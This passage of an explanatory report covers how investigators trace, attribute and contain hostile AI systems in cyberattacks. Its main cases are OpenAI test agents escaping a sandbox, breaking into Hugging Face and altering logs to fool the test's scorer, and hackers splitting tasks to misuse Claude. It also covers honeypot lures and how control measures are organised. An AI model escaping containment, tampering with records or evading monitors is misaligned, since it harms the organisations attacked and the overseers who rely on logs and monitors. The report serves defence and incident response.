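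The other well-known case is the destructive attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea on 19 December, less than four weeks after the attack came to light. Many outside specialists were sceptical because the published evidence looked circumstantial. The following month, Sanger and Fackler (2015) reported in *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* that the government was confident because the NSA had been working its way into North Korean networks since 2010. According to Ynetnews's summary, the agency went through the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the outside world, had help from South Korea and other allies, and placed malware that could track North Korean hackers' computers.

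Even so, the NSA did not stop the attack. The agency had seen signs of it but understood their extent only in retrospect, according to CIO's *Inside North Korea's network, NSA saw signs of Sony attack*. Dawn noted that US intelligence officials would not confirm the report, so this account too comes from unnamed officials, not an official record.

In both cases the agency had chosen its target long before it needed the answer. The same could happen with a hostile AI system run by a known state group. But the NSA should have no foothold in an American laboratory whose test models have escaped, because the laboratory is neither foreign nor an adversary. It would also have no foothold with an operator that had only recently become known. In such cases agencies would have to rely on collected traffic and requests to companies.

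### Japan's rules for collecting traffic

Japan's Active Cyber Defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025, sets out how the state may collect traffic to trace a connection to its source. The rules depend on where the traffic starts and ends. *我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向* (2026), a briefing from KDDI総合研究所, the research arm of a Japanese telecoms company, quotes the relevant articles.

*Transit traffic* passes through Japan between two foreign machines. Most cable traffic between the United States and Asia goes through Japan. The prime minister may have part of the traffic on a facility copied if the facts about a foreign-based attack are extremely hard to learn in any other way. Each approval lasts up to six months and can be extended. The copy may equal no more than 30 percent of the facility's capacity, so on a link running half full it could cover 60 percent of the traffic.

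*Inbound and outbound traffic* has one end in Japan. The government may collect it without consent only if it needs to analyse traffic that involves a particular foreign machine already under suspicion or contains a particular technical marker of the attack, such as a command. Approvals for this collection last three months and can be extended, and the articles on them do not include the 30 percent cap.

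The government can also collect traffic by agreement with the companies that send and receive it, chiefly those running critical infrastructure. They must be willing to discuss an agreement unless they have a good reason not to, but signing one is voluntary. The government analyses only the inbound part of this traffic.

*Domestic traffic*, which starts and ends in Japan, is outside the government's power to collect without consent.

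Software filters the copied data before any official may look at it. It keeps only technical details that appear connected to the attack, such as addresses, times, volumes and commands to machines, and not the text of emails or the content of calls. For transit traffic, the filter must use at least two suspicious items, such as an address and a command. The government must immediately delete everything the filter does not keep. It can hold the rest for about two years, and extend that by up to two years at a time. It may share the results with foreign governments that protect the data to an equivalent standard. Carriers must cooperate unless they have a good reason to refuse. Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025) explains that this cooperation may include connecting equipment for the government.

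A five-member commission supervises all this. The prime minister appoints its members with the consent of both houses of parliament. The commission approves non-consensual collection in advance, inspects how officials handle the data, and reports the number of requests and approvals to parliament. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and people disagree about whether these safeguards are enough. In Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), an expert who testified to parliament on the bill saw no compelling reason to expect a breach of the constitution. The concern remained when the programme started in October 2026, according to テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026).

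Only part of the law is in force. The commission has existed since April 2026. On 1 October 2026 critical infrastructure companies had to start reporting incidents, and the police and Self-Defense Forces gained the power to disable attacking servers. The government has not begun collecting traffic data. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) gives the start date as 23 November 2027, but that is the latest date the law allows, and the government is aiming for autumn 2027. For about a year, Japan can disable a foreign server but has to rely on victims, companies and allies to find it.

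Japan's government is already considering extending its cyberdefense monitoring to domestic traffic. *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that, after a series of data breaches, members of the ruling party argued that cross-border traffic does not provide enough information. On 10 November the cybersecurity minister said the study was only about to begin, according to 日本時事新聞's *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」 古川サイバー担当相* (2026). The question was still under review on 2 December, according to Ziegler's *Japans Regierung will das Kommunikationsgeheimnis im Kampf gegen Cyberangriffe aufweichen* (2026).

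The exclusion could matter a good deal for tracing an AI system. Suppose the system runs on hijacked machines in Nagoya and attacks a bank in Tokyo. If the model is on those machines too, all the traffic could stay inside Japan, and the new powers would not cover it even once they are all in force. If the system sends its requests to a model abroad, that traffic crosses the border, and the government could ask to collect it if it had grounds to suspect the particular foreign machine. An ordinary criminal investigation with warrants would still be possible in either case.

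### A trace through three countries

This example is invented, and its times are assumptions. A hostile AI system attacks a hospital in country A. Its commands pass through three relays, so there are four hops between the machine that issues them and the hospital. Investigators can request each record only after using the previous one to find out where to look.

| What investigators learn | Who holds the record | Legal requests alone | With intelligence access |
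|---|---|---|---|
| The attack reached the hospital through a home router in A | Hospital | 1 day | 1 day |
| The router got its commands from a rented server in B | Carrier in A | 4 days | 2 hours, from stored cable traffic |
| The server got them from a university computer in C | Hosting company in B | 60 days | 2 hours, from stored cable traffic |
| The university computer got them from a machine in a data centre in B | University in C | 45 days | 2 days, through C's own agency |
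| That machine issues the commands | Cloud company in B | 60 days | 1 day, through B's own agency |
| **Total** | | **170 days** | **4 days 4 hours** |

The 170-day estimate is optimistic because it holds only if every record still exists. Suppose the university deletes its logs after 30 days. Investigators learn of the university only on day 65, too late to ask it to preserve them. If the system is still using the same computer, investigators can watch it live. Otherwise the trace ends in country C.

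The figure for intelligence access could easily change too. If the traffic between B and C did not cross a watched cable, investigators would have to go back to the hosting company and wait 60 days. The total would rise to about 64 days, and the university's logs would again be gone before anyone asked for them.

Cooperation saves more time here than secret collection. If police in B and C answered each request in three days, legal requests alone would take 14 days. Three of the four days in the faster trace are also spent waiting for partner agencies. Stored cable traffic is still valuable, especially when a government on the route refuses to help. But an agency may be unwilling to show it to a court, and police would then have to obtain the same records by legal request before a prosecutor could use them.

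Suppose the trace succeeds on the fifth day. The agency has found a machine and may be highly confident that the machine issued the commands, but it does not know who was using it. If the machine was hijacked, its owner is another victim. If it was rented, the cloud company has an account name, an email address and a payment record, any of which may be false or stolen. The agency could not tell from the flow records whether the server belonged to a criminal or to a careless researcher who had left it running.

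If the intruders are human, investigators can leave such a machine running and wait for someone to log in, because hackers have to return to read their results and give new orders. An autonomous system's operator may have logged in only once, to start it, and have no need to return.

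## Telling that an AI is the attacker and finding whose it is

Once investigators reach the machine issuing the commands, they would normally look for the person using it. If the attacker may be an AI system, they also have to find out whether a model is choosing the steps and, if so, which one. Defenders who know a model is doing so can expect a new attempt within seconds of blocking the last one, at any hour. An agency that can identify the model may be able to find a company that holds its logs and can switch it off.

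### Signs that a model is choosing the steps

Pace is the easiest sign of an AI attacker to measure. A fast pace is good evidence that the attacker is not a lone human, but weak evidence that it is an AI model. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company recovered about 17,600 of their actions, spread over 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds, nights included. One person could not keep this up, but a team working in shifts might, and a crude password-guessing script, which makes no decisions, is far faster.

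Analysts learn more from how quickly an intruder tries a sensible alternative after a failure. A person needs time to read the error message and think, while an AI agent may need only a few seconds. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the attacker's actions at Hugging Face failed. Hugging Face listed how quickly an attacker can replace failed paths among the main changes that AI agents bring. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark) describes a smaller case, in which an intruder got in through a flaw in a programming tool and copied an internal database within an hour. Clark's team at the security company Sysdig concluded that an AI agent had done it, partly because of the speed.

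Another sign of an AI attacker is that a method discovered in one session spreads quickly to many others. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to review the July intrusion, found that about 700 agents had taken part. One of them worked out how to extract files from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds were using the method within hours, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. To the victim, these agents would look like unrelated attackers who all adopted the same method at nearly the same time. Human groups also share methods, but seldom among hundreds of members at once.

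The code and text that an intruder leaves behind are harder to interpret. Models tend to write tidy programs with explanatory comments and cheerful, unnecessary status messages. They also make things up, so an intruder that tries a password found nowhere in the victim's systems may be a model that invented it. The security company HiddenLayer retrieved 510 files that the July agents had left in two public repositories. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* lists tools in dozens of separately named families, including four different systems for controlling hijacked machines. A human team would have little reason to write four, so the variety looks more like many agents solving the same problem separately.

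Human hackers also use models to write their scripts, so investigators should give the style of a single file much less weight than the sequence of decisions in the logs.

Defenders can also set up a honeypot, a decoy machine with no legitimate users, where anyone who logs in is an intruder. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research describe adapting one to catch AI agents. They added instructions to the text an intruder sees after connecting, asking for a command that an ordinary attacker would have no reason to run. A script ignores the text, but a person might follow the instructions, so the researchers also timed the response. Nobody can read an unexpected instruction and type a fitting reply in a second or two. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attacks and identified 8 potential AI agents.

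With so few agents among so many attackers, even a very good test produces mostly false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attack in 100,000 would have raised about 81 false alarms alongside the 8 potential agents, so any single alarm would have had a 9 percent chance of being right (8 ÷ 89 ≈ 0.09). This is a good reason to require both the odd command and the quick reply. The trial predates the agents of 2026, which are surely more common, so an alarm today should be more likely to be right.

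But an agent can pass through a decoy unnoticed. To protect users from fraud, developers train their models to ignore instructions hidden in the material they read, and a model that has learned this well will not follow the decoy's. An agent that has already chosen its target will also not visit a decoy elsewhere on the internet, so a defender could put one inside the network it wants to protect, perhaps as a server with an inviting name.

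### Which model, and whose account

Models answer the same questions differently, so researchers can sometimes tell them apart by their answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified 42 versions of language models with over 95 percent accuracy, using as few as eight exchanges. Asking a model for its name works badly because many give the wrong one. An agency would need a way to get the questions to the attacking model, such as a decoy. It would also need a sample of the same model for comparison. It would not have had one in July, when the main attacker was a prototype that OpenAI never released.

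A provider's logs are much better evidence. A company that runs a model for its customers receives every request and produces every reply, so it may have the text of a command from before it reached the victim. Investigators could take an unusual file name and its timestamp from the victim's logs and ask the provider to search for it. One exact match a few seconds earlier would identify the model and the account. Network encryption does not prevent this, because the provider has to read the request to answer it.

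The account may then lead to the operator. Its name and payment details may be false, as with a rented server, but the provider should also know the internet addresses the customer connected from, which give investigators another machine to trace. Investigators have to be quick, because OpenAI, for example, has normally deleted the request logs of developers who build on its models after 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. The trace through three countries took 170 days, by which time such logs would have been gone for months.

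If the operator runs its own copy of a model on rented hardware, investigators have to go to the cloud company instead. The company generally can't see what a customer's software is doing, but it knows which processors the customer rented, when they were busy and who paid. If the model weights are on the customer's disk, analysts can compute a hash, a short number derived from a file's contents, and compare it with the hash of a published model. Matching hashes mean the files are identical. Even slight retraining changes the hash completely, so if the hashes differ, analysts would have to compare the weights themselves to see whether one model descends from the other.

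Cloud companies largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, as banks do, and keep their names, payment details and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule, so it does not bind providers. Even under the rule, a foreign customer who only rented machines to run a finished model would have faced the identity check but not the reporting duty, and an operator with a convincing stolen identity might have passed that check.

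None of these records exist if the operator runs a downloaded or stolen model on its own hardware. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* argues that Anthropic could discover and stop the espionage campaign it reported in 2025 only because the hackers used a model that Anthropic ran itself. The article predicts that attackers will turn to models that anyone can download.

Hugging Face's own investigation shows how private a model can be when it runs on the user's own machines. The company first tried hosted models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone launching one. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines, and noted that no stolen credentials or attack data left those machines. The Chinese developer would have no record of that work, or of an attack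 run the same way. Investigators would have to find the attacker's machine and get to it before the operator wiped it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment through previously unknown flaws in software it relied on. They then attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find material related to the test.

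The dates below come from the summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, and from a technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious scanning. Staff trace it to a test and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a shared server, replaces it and resumes testing |
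| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
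| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Some press reports date the attack from 9 July, when the agents were setting up a relay on another company's cloud service, and others from 11 July, when they got into Hugging Face.

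The agents' busiest day was Saturday the 11th. The IT company noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), reports 7,677 actions that day, 44 percent of the total. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but while the attack was under way nothing combined them or gave them enough priority. An AI system that sorts the company's alerts eventually connected them, and the security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal data. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

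While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the relay and used them to reconstruct the agents' actions in great detail. It recognised early on that they were AI agents, but even with the logs it could not tell whose they were. Its disclosure left open whether somebody had bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used a downloaded model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agents were so sophisticated. That suspicion was correct, but the company could not have identified which laboratory from the agents' sophistication alone.

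OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out whose agents were responsible largely by combining their evidence. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff examined an account on an outside service that the agents had used for storage, and found stolen Hugging Face credentials in it. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its own systems, and that its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

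OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first came across the server name, or whether anyone there recognised it. The two companies were in touch on 17 July but did not link the attack to OpenAI for another three days. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, puts their first contact on 20 July. Both accounts could be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's possible role.

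OpenAI could have stopped its agents much earlier. By 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, its staff had traced the suspicious scanning to the right test and seen that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and move through the network. They had attributed the activity correctly, but decided they did not need to stop the test. The company has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Evidently, knowing that an agent is your own can make its behaviour seem less alarming.

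Hugging Face's cut-off on 13 July protected Hugging Face but did not stop the attacks at their source. On 19 July, agents in new test runs were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the main model's family and locked away the weights, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had full control of its own machines and still overlooked this version for six days, so an outside agency should be slow to announce that it has found every copy.

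The agents also altered records of their own actions, according to METR and Redwood Research, apparently to deceive the automated system that scored the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A developer's logs are therefore good evidence only if the agent could not write to them, and an agency would do well to ask whether it could before relying on them.

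Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, because the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with it. METR and Redwood Research later drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that it would accept those answers as genuine. Without the transcripts, an investigator could correctly infer from the choice of files that the operator was somebody running that test, but would get the purpose slightly wrong.

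Little is public about what the authorities did. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, and Reuters' sources said the company contacted the FBI before OpenAI called about the attack. The FBI declined to comment. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House technology office, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general then told OpenAI to preserve its records, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, described in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). As far as the published accounts show, the companies detected, traced and stopped the attack themselves.

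Only a handful of companies fit Delangue's suspicion, so the FBI might still have shortened the search by asking each one to look for the stolen credentials in its own systems. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, propose to make such cooperation permanent through an exchange in which the major model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt attacking agents together. They also want AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry verifiable identifiers. A hostile operator would omit or fake the identifier, so identifiers would mostly help defenders rule out authorized agents.

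Any such exchange depends on companies being willing to admit their systems' involvement. OpenAI identified itself within a day of making the connection in July. But according to Nolan (2026), its agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and it confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

Schneier, a security expert, said that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. During the five days between the two public statements, nothing published ruled out that such a model was the attacker.

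### An espionage campaign found by the provider

Anthropic's best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when it detected suspicious use of its own model, Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which it published that November, describes how hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful. They split the work into small tasks and told the model it was helping with legitimate security work. Humans built the framework and supervised, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, at a peak of several operations per second.

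Anthropic knew which model was responsible and could see the whole campaign, whereas each victim would have seen at most its own part. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports.

Anthropic could see less of what happened on the victims' systems. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, or information that turned out to be public already. A provider's log records what the model wrote, so someone has to check with the victims before treating it as a record of what the model did. Hugging Face, by contrast, had plenty of evidence about its own servers but none from the model's side until OpenAI called.

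Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. Anthropic's published report contained hardly any evidence that outsiders could use to test the attribution. A security consultant quoted by The Stack complained that the report did not offer a single "attribution hint". According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report included no indicators of compromise and left little room for outside checking. These indicators are traces such as addresses and file hashes. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish them so that other defenders can look for the same attack.

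Other critics doubted that the model had done as much as Anthropic claimed. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who did not believe that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. That doubt is harder to sustain now, because within a year OpenAI's agents had carried out a more ambitious intrusion with no human choosing the target.

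The complaint about evidence still stands. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that Claude had overstated its findings and invented some data, which partly answers the charge of exaggeration but doesn't support the link to China. Just Security defends publishing the report because it helps companies learn to work together against such campaigns, but notes that some experts wanted more detail, such as sample prompts. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold that detail, since account information can reveal how it detects abuse and prompts can be copied. The agencies it briefed may have seen better evidence. Everyone else can reasonably accept that somebody misused Claude, which Anthropic could observe directly, but should put less weight on the claim that a state was behind it.

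### A false tip and a week of outages

The signs of machine operation are most useful when an attacker does a lot in one place. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026).

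This case is difficult to attribute, though it was hardly an attack. The police had one form with some plausible text in it. There was no unusual pace, string of failures or other reason to call in an investigator, and marking it as spam was sensible. Only Anthropic had records that could connect the tip to a model, and somebody had to read them before they were of any use. Anthropic disclosed the episode on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without anyone intending it. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

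An earlier review had shown that evidence of an attack can go unnoticed in such records. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, according to the security company Sophos, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months.

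Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press reported that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

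Five large failures in a week can happen by chance more often than people expect. If, for illustration, failures that make national news happen independently at an average of one a week, the probability of five or more in a given week is about 0.37 percent. The probability of at least one such week in a year is about 17 percent (1 − 0.9963⁵² ≈ 0.17). The true rate may be lower, which would make the cluster more surprising. But failures are not fully independent, so clusters are more likely than this calculation suggests.

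At least one of the outages was connected to AI. Organisations have been rushing to patch flaws that AI systems have found, and a rushed patch can itself break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching. An investigator looking for a link to AI there would have found one, and could easily have mistaken it for an attack. Engineers can usually check within hours whether somebody installed a patch or changed a setting just before a failure, and it is worth waiting for their answer before telling a minister that an AI is attacking the country.

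## What containment means and where access can be cut

Defenders can start cutting off a hostile AI system before they know who is behind it. A hospital can block a network address within minutes of noticing it, and a cloud company can disconnect a server without identifying the customer who rented it. Each step stops only part of what the system is doing, so an official who announces that an attack is "over" should say which part has stopped.

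### Isolation, containment, eradication and recovery

*Isolation* means cutting off a machine, account or network from everything around it. *Containment* means stopping the AI system from reaching new targets or resources, even if copies of it survive. *Eradication* means removing every working copy and every foothold, such as a stolen password or an account the system created for itself. *Recovery* means restoring services and checking that the attack doesn't resume. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) give US civilian agencies standard procedures for this work, but CISA wrote them for intrusions in general, not for AI systems.

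Suppose an AI agent breaks into a freight company and installs itself on 30 office computers. At noon on Monday, the company isolates the office by disconnecting it from the internet. But the agent has also started two servers on the company's cloud account and keeps attacking the company's customers from there. By six o'clock, the cloud company has suspended both servers, the freight company has replaced its passwords, and the model provider has closed the account the agent was using. The defenders have now contained the agent, because it can no longer reach anything new.

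They have not eradicated it. One copy of the agent software is in Sunday night's backup, and another is on the laptop of a manager who is on holiday. On Friday the staff wipe the 30 computers, restore them from the backup and reconnect the office. The restored copy starts up and looks for a model to use. If it finds a forgotten access key in an old file, the attack begins again.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the same distinction for much larger emergencies. An AI system may survive containment as long as it can't operate freely, but responders have to neutralise it before they lift the restrictions, or they will face the same emergency again. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices.

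The framework covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it offers a response plan only for the costly ones. It divides these into adversarial incidents, where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, such as many trading systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of escalating measures for adversarial incidents, and circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock market, for accidental ones. Each kind has three classes of severity. The lowest calls for steps such as closer monitoring, isolation and automatic kill switches. The middle class calls for dividing up networks and denying the system computing power, and the highest calls for measures as drastic as shutting down power supplies.

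An agency might struggle to classify a real case as adversarial or accidental. Nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, which makes the intrusion sound accidental, but the agents looked for another route whenever one failed. Gruetzemacher separates the two kinds because an adversary adapts to the response, while an accidental process stops once responders break the connections that drive it. An agency could therefore observe how the system reacts to the first block, without knowing anybody's intentions. The framework also doesn't cover detection and verification, which would probably take up most of an agency's first day.

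### What defenders can cut

The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that whoever has to act is willing and already knows which account, machine or name to act on.

| What defenders cut | Who can do it | How fast | What else breaks | What the system may do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Whoever issued them | Minutes for one key, days for a whole company | Staff log-ins and automated jobs that use them | Use others it has already taken |
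| Access to a hosted model | The model's provider or a reseller | Minutes | The account's real owner loses service | Hijack another account or run a downloaded model |
| Rented machines | The cloud company | Minutes | Anything else on those machines | Rent from another company |
| Domain names | The company that sold the name or the registry that runs its ending | Hours to days | Legitimate websites and email under the same name | Use another name, or an address directly |
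| Internet addresses | Network operators | Minutes on one network, days across many | Everyone who shares the address | Attack through another relay |
| A data centre | Its owner | Minutes to hours | Every customer inside | Carry on from copies elsewhere |

Cancelling a known key is quick, but changing a password doesn't always close sessions that are already open, and many systems issue temporary passes that stay valid for about an hour regardless. Credentials that nobody knows the intruder has are harder to deal with. Cyber agencies in several countries warned in a 2020 advisory, summarised by Security Magazine, that an early password reset may fix nothing, because the intruder probably holds several sets of credentials. Replacing every credential at once may break payroll or nightly backups that depended on the old ones.

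Access to a hosted model is often the best thing to cut first, because many copies may share it. If several hundred agents send their requests through one account, closing it stops them all, whereas blocking a network address closes only one route for some of them. The provider has to find the account first, and if the account was hijacked, closing it may cut off a customer who needs it. An agent with access to several providers would also keep running if it lost one.

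Switching off a whole model cuts off legitimate users too, as happened in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order was not meant to stop an attack in progress. But if an agency couldn't identify an attacker's account and asked the provider to switch off the whole model, it would cause the same disruption, and some of the users cut off would be defending networks.

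Losing a hosted model may weaken the attacker without stopping it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 for anyone to download. The test used a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. On average, the leading American models reached step 28.5 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one out of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. A system that had to fall back on Kimi K3 would fail more often, which would give defenders more time.

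When a cloud company stops a rented machine, it does better to disconnect it from the network than to switch it off, which would erase the machine's working memory. That memory may hold encryption keys, recent commands and the address of whatever the agent was communicating with. The company can copy the memory and disk before switching the machine off, which usually takes minutes to hours. Meanwhile, an operator with another stolen payment card can rent a replacement elsewhere.

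Cutting access through a domain name takes longer because computers store the answers they get from the internet's directory and reuse them for anything from a few minutes to two days. Some infected machines therefore keep contacting the old server after the name has changed hands. Defenders can point the name at a server of their own, known as a sinkhole. Each infected machine that contacts it reveals its address, which gives defenders a list of victims to warn. Sinkholes work well against malware with a fixed list of names, but an AI agent that loses its names could register more or agree on a different meeting place, if it still has some way to reach the other agents.

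Network operators can block an address by dropping all traffic to and from it. Italy has a system that requires internet providers to block addresses used for pirated football streams within 30 minutes of a report. In February 2024 the system blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which serves many websites from shared addresses, and unrelated sites became unreachable along with the pirate one. Blocking an address during an attack could cut off the websites of hospitals or banks in the same way. A block in one country also leaves the address reachable from everywhere else.

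Disconnecting a data centre stops everything in it, and most have more than one important tenant. When a battery fire hit a South Korean government data centre in September 2025, more than 600 public services went offline, and officials needed weeks to restore them all. A planned disconnection would destroy no equipment and should be easier to reverse. It makes most sense when a large model is running in the data centre and staff can't tell which machines the model has taken over. They would also have to be fairly sure that no copy had already left.

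Sometimes it is easier to take the targets offline. In September 2026 federal authorities warned of an imminent cyber threat to Kiteworks, a company whose software transfers sensitive files, and Kiteworks advised a precautionary shutdown over the weekend. *Kiteworks lifts shutdown advisory after 'credible threat intelligence' from federal authorities* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company used the time to find and patch a previously unknown critical flaw, and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. Nothing public shows that the threat was an AI system. But a shutdown like this works against any attacker and needs no attribution, though a hospital could not close for a weekend so easily.

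Defenders also have to decide whether to cut each point of access as they find it or wait and cut them all together. The 2020 advisory lists blocking an attacker's infrastructure too early as a common mistake, because the attacker notices and changes tactics, and defenders lose sight of them. Against human attackers, a few days of quiet watching may be worth it. An AI system working at the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, one action every 22 seconds, would take nearly a thousand more actions during a six-hour wait. Defenders will therefore usually have to cut access sooner, when they know less about the intrusion. They can partly compensate by arranging the cuts beforehand. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert published on 30 November, tells organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions"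 during an incident.

### The October 2026 guidance

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. In October the US government responded with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The contribution from NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), which writes US technical standards, came from CAISSI, the body that assesses AI models. The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

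| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls on agents<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Check that the monitors work and secure them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit the unwanted activity and shut it down |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents go back to work |
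| Report | 8. Work with those affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Inform the public |

Under the first practice, companies should give an agent only the access its task needs, run it on machines they discard afterwards, and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should design these controls expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. The agencies ask companies to pay particular attention to any channel through which a model could copy its weights or run unmonitored. Companies should also build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and write a policy for responding to defined scenarios. The second practice includes drills and a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

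Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that they warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

All ten practices are voluntary, though the NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them. A company that adopts them still writes its own shutdown policy, decides what counts as an incident and judges how severe it is. The agencies list a common severity scale under future work. Until one exists, two companies could see the same warning signs and reasonably make opposite decisions.

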